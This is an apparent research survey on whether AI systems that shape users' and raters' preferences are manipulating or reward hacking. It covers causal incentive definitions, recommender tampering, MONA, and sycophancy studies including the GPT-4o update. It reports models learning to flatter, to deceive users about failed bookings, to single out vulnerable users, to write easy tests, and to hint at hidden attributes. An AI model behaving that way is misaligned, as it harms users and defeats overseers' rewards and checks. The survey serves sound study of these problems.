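The benchmark measures the direction in which an assistant pushes people more than the methods it uses. An assistant could lose points for frankly advising a user to take the money, yet do well while flattering the user about palindromes. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values partly because more ordinary moral conflicts triggered the models' safety refusals. Each test is a single message, so the benchmark cannot detect nagging or repeated exposure. People also disagree about what to look for. When 468 people assessed 900 answers covering the six behaviours,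 each person's scores had an average agreement of only 0.32 with the mean of the others' scores, where 1 is perfect. The grading model agreed with the human average somewhat better, at 0.58.

Many people seem to object to influence even when it isn't manipulative. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, written by participants in the PRISM survey. Of these, 18 percent opposed AI that tries to influence users and 1 percent wanted it, which made it the most widely rejected trait. The category also includes biased AI, and some of these respondents were worried mainly about political or commercial slant. Others wanted to make their own decisions, though opposition to all influence, taken literally, would rule out the music teacher. The question did not mention influence, so respondents who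 left it out may have had no objection or may not have thought of it.

### What transcripts can show

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's rules. Testing a model's answers works well for rules about what an assistant may say, but for most of the philosophical criteria, the conversation provides only part of the evidence.

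| Question | What a transcript can show | What a checker must learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant lie? | The claim it made | Whether the claim is true |
| Did it leave out something important? | Which facts it mentioned | Which facts it had, and which the user already knew |
| Did it flatter or press the user? | The compliments and repeated requests | Whether the praise was deserved, and what happened in other conversations |
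| Was the influence hidden? | Any explanation the assistant gave | What the user noticed |
| Would the earlier self have agreed? | Any consent the user gave | What the user valued before using the assistant |
| Does the later self approve after disclosure? | Nothing, unless someone asked | The user's answer to an independent account of what happened |
| Did the user direct the change? | Whether the assistant accepted a refusal | What the user set out to do, and what alternatives they had |
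| Did influence run both ways? | Any points either side conceded | Whether the concessions lasted |

Comparing many transcripts can reveal patterns that a single transcript would not. Testers could ask the assistant the inbox question while posing as 100 users who sound anxious about privacy and 100 who sound relaxed. If it told 90 of the relaxed users about the staff's access but only 20 of the anxious ones, it would be withholding the fact mostly from the people most likely to act on it. This test requires no knowledge of anyone's history, and it works whether or not the assistant has intentions.

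A transcript alone can't establish whether a particular person was misled. Suppose two users receive the same one-sided pitch, which leaves out who can read their messages, and both grant access. One used to work for the company and already knows who can read them, while the other doesn't. The transcripts are identical, but the omission misled only the second user.

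## Is shaping a rater's preferences a form of gaming?

When a system changes what a rater wants and then receives a higher rating, someone could object that the influence wronged the rater. They could also object that it defeated the purpose of the reward, so that developers can no longer learn from the rating what they collected it to find out. Only the second objection is a charge of reward hacking, and either can be true without the other.

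Suppose a developer trains a stop-smoking assistant, using users' reports of how little they want a cigarette as the reward. The assistant frightens one user with an invented test result, and the user's craving disappears for good. The lie wrongs the user, but the assistant has not gamed its reward, because the reports reflect a real loss of craving, as the developer intended.

Suppose a developer asks twenty volunteers to rate poems, to learn what newcomers to poetry enjoy. The volunteers agree to let the system introduce them to harder poems, and three months later they love unrhymed verse that most newcomers find dull. They are glad of the change, and nobody has wronged them. But the system now earns higher ratings with poems that newcomers enjoy less. This is hacking by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because the proxy (the volunteers' ratings) has risen while the true reward (newcomers'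 enjoyment) has fallen.

### Three possible answers

A system can shift raters' preferences without gaming its reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the data they later receive, and they stress that such changes can be desirable. A good collision alarm, for example, makes drivers brake, which prevents some of the crashes it predicts. Tastes can also shift without any pressure from a reward. A feed that picked articles at random would still make some readers fonder of the topics they happened to see, but it would not be gaming a reward.

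Another answer is that preference shaping is gaming only if the means are illegitimate, such as lying or nagging. This correctly excludes an honest music teacher, but it gets both of the cases above wrong. It counts the stop-smoking assistant as gaming, even though the assistant's reward measured what it was meant to measure. The poetry system's reward failed to do that, yet the system would not count as gaming. This answer also means that nobody can tell whether a reward has failed until philosophers agree on what manipulation is.

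A more promising answer is that shaping a rater's preferences is gaming if it happens because it raises the score. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise that score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. In many settings, including news, they would call changing the users cheating.

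### What "because" means for an algorithm

An algorithm may have no motives, so this answer needs a definition of "because" that doesn't depend on them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives one based on causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In its diagram of a recommender, the posts shown affect the user's clicks along two paths, one direct and one through the user's opinions.

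The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every best policy and for some action d,

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the total score, and U_{X_d} is the score the system would get if X took the value it would have had under action d, while everything else followed from what the system actually did.

Suppose a system shows a reader two poems, a week apart. The reader has a 60 percent chance of approving a joke poem and a 50 percent chance of approving rhymed couplets. Reading couplets this week would raise the chance for couplets next week to 80 percent, while reading a joke poem would not change the reader's taste. Showing couplets twice earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 approvals on average, and showing jokes twice earns 1.2, so the best policy is to show couplets. Without the change in taste, the same couplets would earn only 1.0, so the system has an incentive to control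 the reader's taste.

Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive can exist only where a path leads from the decision through X to the score. Developers can check for a path without knowing any numbers, though the path doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive, the definition excludes side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this narrower definition with intention. On its account, an agent causes an outcome intentionally only if the outcome helps it achieve its utility.

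Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, turned this into a test of what a system has learned. They say that a system exploits user tampering if its policy π makes a different choice from π′ in at least one situation. π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. In the poem example, training leads to couplets in the real world and jokes in the other, so the system exploits user tampering.

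They also simulated a recommender that showed political posts to five kinds of user in sessions of 30 posts. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a right-wing one. The simulation assumed, loosely based on studies of social media, that posts from the opposing side made users keener on their own. The trained recommender first inferred which way a user leaned, then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts for roughly the second quarter of the session. Each right-wing post got about 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one would have, but made the user more likely to click on later left-wing posts. The recommender used the same kind of strategy on everyone except the centrist. Because the simulation was designed so that this strategy could work, it shows that ordinary training can find such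 a strategy, but not how often real recommenders do.

Developers can also expose a system to this kind of incentive by accident. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. Ordinary training led to honest predictions near zero. The researchers then trained many copies at once and periodically replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This could produce high levels of cheating, even though the measure of success was the same.

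### A teacher whose pay depends on satisfaction

Suppose a school bases the music teacher's pay on how satisfied a student is at the end of term, and the teacher spends the term leading the student to love atonal music. The lessons affect the student's taste, which affects the pay, so the incentive is present. The teacher also fails Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, because a teacher paid this way would be unlikely to spend a term on music the student finds ugly if lessons could not change anyone's taste. Yet most people would call this good teaching.

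One way to defend the teacher against the charge of gaming is to ask whether they would have taught the same course on a flat salary. If so, the pay did not cause the change in the student's taste. A teacher who switched to catchy film tunes because fans of those tunes give higher marks would fail this test. The test makes sense for people, who have reasons to teach besides money. It is much less clear for a system trained only on satisfaction, because without that reward there is no trained policy to compare it with.

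A better fix is to consider what the reward was for. If the school pays for satisfaction because it wants students to grow into unfamiliar music, it meant to pay for the change in taste. If it wants to know which lessons suit students' existing tastes, the same teaching makes satisfaction a poor measure. Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction. The collision alarm changes its data in a way that serves the goal of fewer crashes, while a news feed that manipulates its readers gets no better at predicting the interests they already had.

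Shaping a rater's preferences is therefore gaming when the shift happened because it raises the score and the developer did not intend to reward such shifts. A developer who wants to serve the taste a reader already has would object to the couplets, but one who simply wants readers to enjoy as many poems as possible would not.

Whether shaping a rater's preferences is gaming depends on whose purpose counts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve users' wishes while gradually moving them towards commercially or politically valuable ends. If the company training the system wanted that result, the system has not gamed the company's reward. But the company could not honestly cite users' approval as evidence that the system serves the wishes they had at the start.

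### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what language models learn when users' reactions provide the reward. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations began from 128,000 situations in four settings.

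| Setting | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good first experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

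Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned it too.

Not all of this is preference shaping. The users with failed bookings were wrong about the facts, and those who asked for support or agreement already wanted it. The setting with risky choices comes closest to it, because the model's advice changed what users did, which affected how they rated the rest of the conversation. The researchers concede that this setting was unrealistic. The experiments are therefore better evidence that training exploits raters' existing weaknesses than that it gives them new preferences.

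In another experiment in the therapy-style setting, only some users were willing to reward harmful support. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and behaved harmfully only towards them, since this policy earns the most approval from both groups. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible.

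Such behaviour is easy to miss. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36 percent chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. When the researchers let a similar model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A causal test of gaming doesn't rely on such misleading reasons, because it compares what a system does under different conditions.

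Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even at up to 75 percent of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the model's test scores, so it looked safer than it was. The other was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers compared several versions of the veto, including one with written principles and one with a five-point harm scale. Vetoes often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

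No real people took part in these experiments. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was also too unstable to show whether longer contact makes the problem worse, so the study provides little evidence about influence that builds up over weeks.

Later evidence from real users is mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. The model became overly flattering, and the company withdrew the update. In its early assessment, OpenAI said this signal was one of several changes that may have contributed. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

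*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that had the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. When a conversation seemed to have actually distorted a user's beliefs, approval was still above average, but when it seemed to have distorted their value judgments or actions, approval was well below average. This suggests that people do not always reward influence over their values, though a system that changed those values without users later regretting it would get higher ratings.

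The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that most proposals for training models not to manipulate people have had mixed success or require cumbersome evaluations. For instance, rewarding true answers can encourage deception that is harder to detect.

### Taking the person's wants out of the score

A veto works only if the judge recognizes bad influence. Other remedies are meant to remove the incentive to influence raters, so that nobody has to decide which preferences a person ought to have.

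Everitt and colleagues suggested scoring a recommender on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Developers could train that model on posts shown individually, so that its predictions would not include the effects of earlier posts. The recommender would then gain nothing by changing the user's preferences. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user who became interested in politics independently of the recommender would still see little about it.

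Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a more general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately controlling it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The system then maximizes only the part of its effect on the score that does not pass through anything delicate. If Z is the reader's taste and Z_ā is the taste they would have after a default action ā, the system chooses the action a that maximizes

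E[U(a, Z_ā)].

With the joke poem as the default, couplets twice now score 1.0 and jokes twice score 1.2, so the system shows the jokes.

Such a system can still respond to changes it didn't seek. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round, though it will use the short path if the person has already fallen in. Similarly, if a friend taught the reader to love couplets, the system could start showing couplets.

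The default can be set by what a trusted policy would do, by a rule for how preferences usually develop, or by holding the person's current preferences fixed. Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences.

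Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. The influence budget in *Constructive Alignment* would also limit accidental changes, but someone has to measure them. A path-specific objective instead requires a causal model of how the system affects people, and when there is more than one time step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that the objective depends on.

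Developers also have to decide what is delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. If musical taste is delicate, an AI music teacher has no incentive either to help a student love anything new or to prevent it. Krueger and colleagues think it is often better for an AI to have no incentive to change people than to have an incentive to preserve their preferences, because people should remain free to respond to good arguments and evidence.

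### Taking the future out of the score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a remedy that does not require a list of delicate things. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, each action a in state s earns

r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The action gets no credit for rewards that arrive later. The system therefore gains nothing by changing a reader this week so that they give higher ratings next week. The overseer can still consider the long term, and could mark down clickbait that purely short-sighted training would reward.

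In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward by passing them. This is a little like influencing the person who will grade you. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote valid but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on independent ones. With the new method, the model earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on the independent tests.

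In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. Ordinary training, unlike the new method, led the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully.

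The protection depends on the overseer judging a plan in advance. When the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model later made, the hidden hints returned. Hindsight feedback has this problem because it can reward a system for influencing whatever determines the outcome. Advance approval removes that reward, but the rater can still be misled by false promises.

Automating the overseer may also be difficult. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced ideal approval with a learned approximation in a simple grid game. The best version never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under ideal approval. Heath's version had far less training, so the low figure may be weak evidence about learned approval in general.

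Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for 2025 systems. It can reduce performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. They also say that the method cannot fix sycophancy within a single reply, and that the system still has an incentive to make the overseer believe an action will turn out well.

### Judges who have never used the system

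Developers could instead collect ratings from people whom the system has had no chance to influence. In the poetry example, they would recruit new volunteers every month. If regular users approved of 80 percent of the unrhymed poems and new readers approved of only 45 percent, the regular users' ratings would be a poor guide to what newcomers like. Training on the new readers' ratings would also stop rewarding the system for changing the regular users' preferences. Williams and colleagues add that a system usually has no information about an outside annotator, so it can exploit weaknesses that many annotators share but can't tailor its approach to one person.

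The 35-point gap would not show whether the regular users had learned to appreciate the poems or had merely got used to them. New readers are also the wrong judges of what suits a particular person. A student who has spent a year with atonal music knows more about what they enjoy than a newcomer does, and outside ratings would leave out that knowledge. Outside judges can also miss bad influence. The model that vetoed conversations for Williams and colleagues had no history with the chatbot. It detected blatant harm well but often missed subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

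### Influence within a single answer

Judges who have never used the system are exposed to its influence as soon as they start reading. Suppose a chatbot compliments a reader's taste before presenting the goldfish poem, and the compliment makes the reader enjoy the poem more. New judges would feel the same effect, and short-sighted training would still reward the compliment because it raises approval immediately. A path-specific objective could treat the reader's mood as delicate, but poems are supposed to affect mood, so the system would also lose its reason to write a moving one.

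Developers could test parts of an answer separately. They might show the poem with the compliment to half the judges and without it to the other half. If 70 percent approved with the compliment and 55 percent without it, they could use 55 percent as the score. This is easy with a compliment, because the poem is complete without it. It is harder with a wistful first line that sets up the joke at the end. Removing that line would also lower approval, but the line is part of the poem. An experiment can measure how much each part raises approval, but developers have to decide what a reader may reasonably like before they can call one part a trick and the other a merit.

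## Can advice win approval and still fail the person who takes it?

Advice is the clearest case in which a system could win people's approval and still fail them by their own standards. Unlike readers of a poem, people who take advice act on it and live with the result, so they may later conclude, with good reason, that advice they once rated highly did them harm. Their own judgment still matters, because nobody else can decide what working longer hours is worth to them or whether a friendship is worth saving.

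To show that people approve of advice that fails them, researchers need to know both how people rated the advice and how it turned out for them. Ratings are much easier to collect than outcomes.

### Flattery after a quarrel

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 language models and human advisers endorse what an advice-seeker has done or plans to do. The models did so 49 percent more often overall. On 3,027 general advice questions the gap was 48 percent, which appears to mean 48 percentage points above the human rate of 39 percent.

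The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder describes one case from the study in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

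These percentages cover only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. On the general questions, a typical model gave 885 such replies, fewer than a third of the total. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports the same pattern with other ways of counting. According to the preprint, the tests ran between March and August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with plans published in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes in which the forum had sided against them, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical version of GPT-4o. The table compares people who received flattery with people who received criticism.

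| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been flattered. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering adviser more and said they were more likely to return to it, by about 13 percent in the live experiment.

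A warm tone made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a person had written it, but flattery swayed them just as much when they thought the reply came from an AI. A lower trust rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an adviser has less influence.

Whether the flattering replies hacked people's approval depends on whether the advice should have led them to make amends. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think it should have. In the real quarrels, nobody knew who was at fault. The researchers had instructed the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it may have talked some people into apologies they did not owe. The researchers measured people's intentions right after the advice and did not check whether anyone later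 regretted apologizing or not apologizing.

### Adding a neutral adviser

Because Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with criticism, the difference they found could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. They acknowledge this and explain that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Compared with one conversation with the neutral model, one conversation with a flattering model did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. Blaming someone is different from refusing to apologize,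 but the result suggests that criticism may account for part of the effect in the earlier experiments.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the person might be acting unwisely.

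People found the flattering conversations more helpful than the neutral ones and felt better after them. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people. The most likely explanation is that they were judging those people against a different standard. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, but in the flattering group the gap was only 0.13 points.

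This is a small effect on one of the study's exploratory measures, and flattery had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them. Still, ratings of a conversation are unlikely to capture this kind of harm, because someone who finds their friends a little less satisfying has no obvious reason to blame a chatbot and may keep rating it highly.

### Two or three weeks after the advice

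In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute followed up with people to see whether they had acted on a chatbot's advice. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a health, career or relationship problem, while a control group talked to it about hobbies.

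Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the hobby group. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 percent said they had. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow the advice when the chatbot had flattered them more. The flattery may not be the cause, since people who are inclined to follow advice may also draw more of it.

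The advice did not improve well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group right afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

The researchers also asked people whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a 5-point scale than those who had not. The difference was just as large in the hobby group, so it may reflect the kind of person who follows suggestions, or the satisfaction of having done something, rather than any special value in advice about personal problems. A developer who saw only the higher ratings might still conclude that the advice worked.

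The trial does not show that the advice was bad. Someone who follows good advice to leave a comfortable job may be more anxious three weeks later but glad of the decision two years later. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. A filter blocked potentially harmful replies that would otherwise have reached 22 participants. Some influence also seemed to help. Users whose chatbot had personal information about them were more likely to follow its advice (77.7 percent versus 73.6 percent) and reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than users whose chatbot had none.

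Ratings can also change because people get used to an adviser. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had the results of a survey about the user, and others had no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came more from repeated use than from personalization. A change in someone's ratings over a week is therefore weak evidence that the advice got better or worse.

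### Approval and regret in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarize them in groups. They looked for conversations that could distort three things:

- Beliefs, as when Claude confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that someone is spying on them.
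- Value judgments, as when a user relies on Claude to decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- Actions, as when a user sends a partner a message that Claude wrote word for word.

The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people are most likely to want personal advice, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development.

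Some users came back to say they regretted what they had done. In about 50 cases, Claude had drafted or coached messages that people sent to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many then wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is unusually direct evidence that advice failed people by their own standards. In another group of about 50, users had adopted false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still held the beliefs.

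The researchers compared these patterns with approval in more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8 percent of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received above-average approval. Only conversations in which users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values scored well below average.

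The low scores don't necessarily show that ratings catch bad advice in the end, because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret and so partly selected for unhappy users. It would miss people who regretted the advice a month later and never told Claude. Hindsight feedback could reach some of them.

### Who clicks the thumb

The ratings come only from users who chose to give them, which makes it hard to infer what users in general like. Suppose personal and technical conversations both satisfy 60 percent of users, and 2 percent of dissatisfied users leave a rating after either kind. If 10 percent of satisfied users leave a rating after a personal conversation, but only 6 percent do after a technical one, personal conversations will get 88 percent thumbs-up and technical ones 82 percent. Users would appear to prefer personal conversations although they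 were equally satisfied with both.

In the real data, conversations with potential distortion had higher approval across subject areas, so the mix of topics does not explain the difference. Timing might explain some of it. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7 percent in October 2024 to 83.7 percent a year later, and potential distortion became more common over the same period. If conversations with potential distortion came disproportionately from the later months, they would get more positive ratings than the average for the whole period even if users were indifferent to the distortion.

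Selection is less of a defence for a developer who trains directly on the clicks. In the invented example, training would reward the system for whatever produced the 88 percent, whether or not those users were more satisfied.

Developers normally train a reward model on more carefully collected comparisons, and the researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit distorting answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select the best. Stronger selection did not much change the share of distorting answers, so this reward model did not reproduce the apparent preference in the thumbs data, but it did not correct for it either. However, the model that graded the answers was unreliable, and sometimes graded two answers with the same advice differently because one added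 a phrase such as "but you know best".

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used clicks to train the GPT-4o update it released on 25 April 2025, which made ChatGPT overly flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". A good adviser would help an angry or impulsive person slow down. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

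The company had a sensible reason for using the ratings. It explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism, that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". But something may also have gone wrong when a user gives a thumbs-up. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, drew a similar distinction in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the model. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company had not explicitly told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of favourable A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. Users then complained, so human judgment still exposed the problem. A person may enjoy one flattering reply but object on discovering that the model praises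 everything.

OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add safeguards for honesty. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* also quotes OpenAI admitting that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and saying that it would now become a more meaningful part of the company's safety work.

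Reducing sycophancy seems technically possible. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team could modify models to make them less sycophantic, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical. It is harder for a developer to decide how much approval to give up and who has the authority to make that choice.

### Comfort, deference and paternalism

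A developer who discounts users' approval of flattering advice may be acting paternalistically, overriding their choice for their own good. Someone who asks whether they should have visited their father more often before he died may want comfort rather than a balanced assessment. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

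High ratings can also be deserved. In two studies with 210 participants in total, *When AI Gives Advice* found that experts ranked advice from language models above top-voted Reddit advice, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. The experts were judging advice given to other people, so flattery was less likely to sway them.

People may reasonably want to defer, as patients do to doctors. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deference is not harmful in itself and that the high ratings could reflect a real desire for it. A user who knows that they write badly when upset might ask Claude to draft a difficult message because the draft will express their values better than their own would. The transcript could look much like that of a user who later regrets deferring.

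The standards researchers use instead of approval can also be disputed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit verdicts may reflect the norms of one community. For someone who habitually apologizes to a domineering partner, a reply saying they did nothing wrong could be the best advice they have had. A developer who penalized every such reply would impose the forum's outlook on a person it does not fit.

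These objections have less force when people mistake comfort for an assessment. Participants in the live experiment described the flattering model as "objective" and "fair", and according to the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical model. They seem to have believed they were getting an outside opinion, so giving them a real one would not override what they wanted. An assistant could also ask whether a user wants comfort or an opinion, and then offer comfort without claiming that the user was right.

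Paternalism is also not the issue when advice affects someone else. If an assistant asks a user to consider how a friend experienced their quarrel, it does so partly for the friend's sake, and the user's approval cannot determine what the friend deserves.

The objection is strongest for a user who knows what flattery does and still wants it. As with manipulation, disclosure would be a useful test, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest studying whether warnings about the consequences change people's choices. Suppose developers told users about the three-week results and 40 percent still chose the flattering model. A difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction would be a weak reason to overrule them. But if the developers trained a single model on everyone's ratings, and flattering answers got more thumbs-up, the 60 percent who had declined flattery would get it too.

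## If an AI argues raters into new moral views, is that moral progress or gaming?

Suppose raters score an AI system's answers about whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. At first, 40 percent approve of answers that condemn the experiments. After the system argues with them for a year, 70 percent approve. If the raters' values are the standard, the system has raised its score by changing the standard. But people also learn from moral arguments they first reject. A rule against changing anyone's moral views would prevent that learning and preserve today's values, including the mistaken ones.

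Using ratings only from people the system has never argued with would not avoid the dilemma. If 60 percent of these raters reject its view of the experiments, training on their ratings would push the system to stop arguing for that view, even if the argument is good. Developers would still have to decide whether the raters it persuaded had learned something.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

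In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts even when those acts would do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall.

The researchers measured people's moral outlook with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the act does enough good that the two theories disagree about it. In the other ten it does less good, and both theories reject it. If i is the share of acts a person rejects in the first set and c the share in the second, the usual formulas for the two outlooks are

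U = c − i and D = i / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects six of the ten more beneficial acts and nine of the ten less beneficial ones has a utilitarian score U of 0.3 and a deontological score D of 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. U measures how much the consequences affect the person's verdicts, and D measures how strongly the person rejects harm regardless of consequences, so one score can change without the other.

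In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed every dilemma with a randomly assigned chatbot before judging again. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas alone once more. The table gives average scores on a scale that includes negative values.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
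| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
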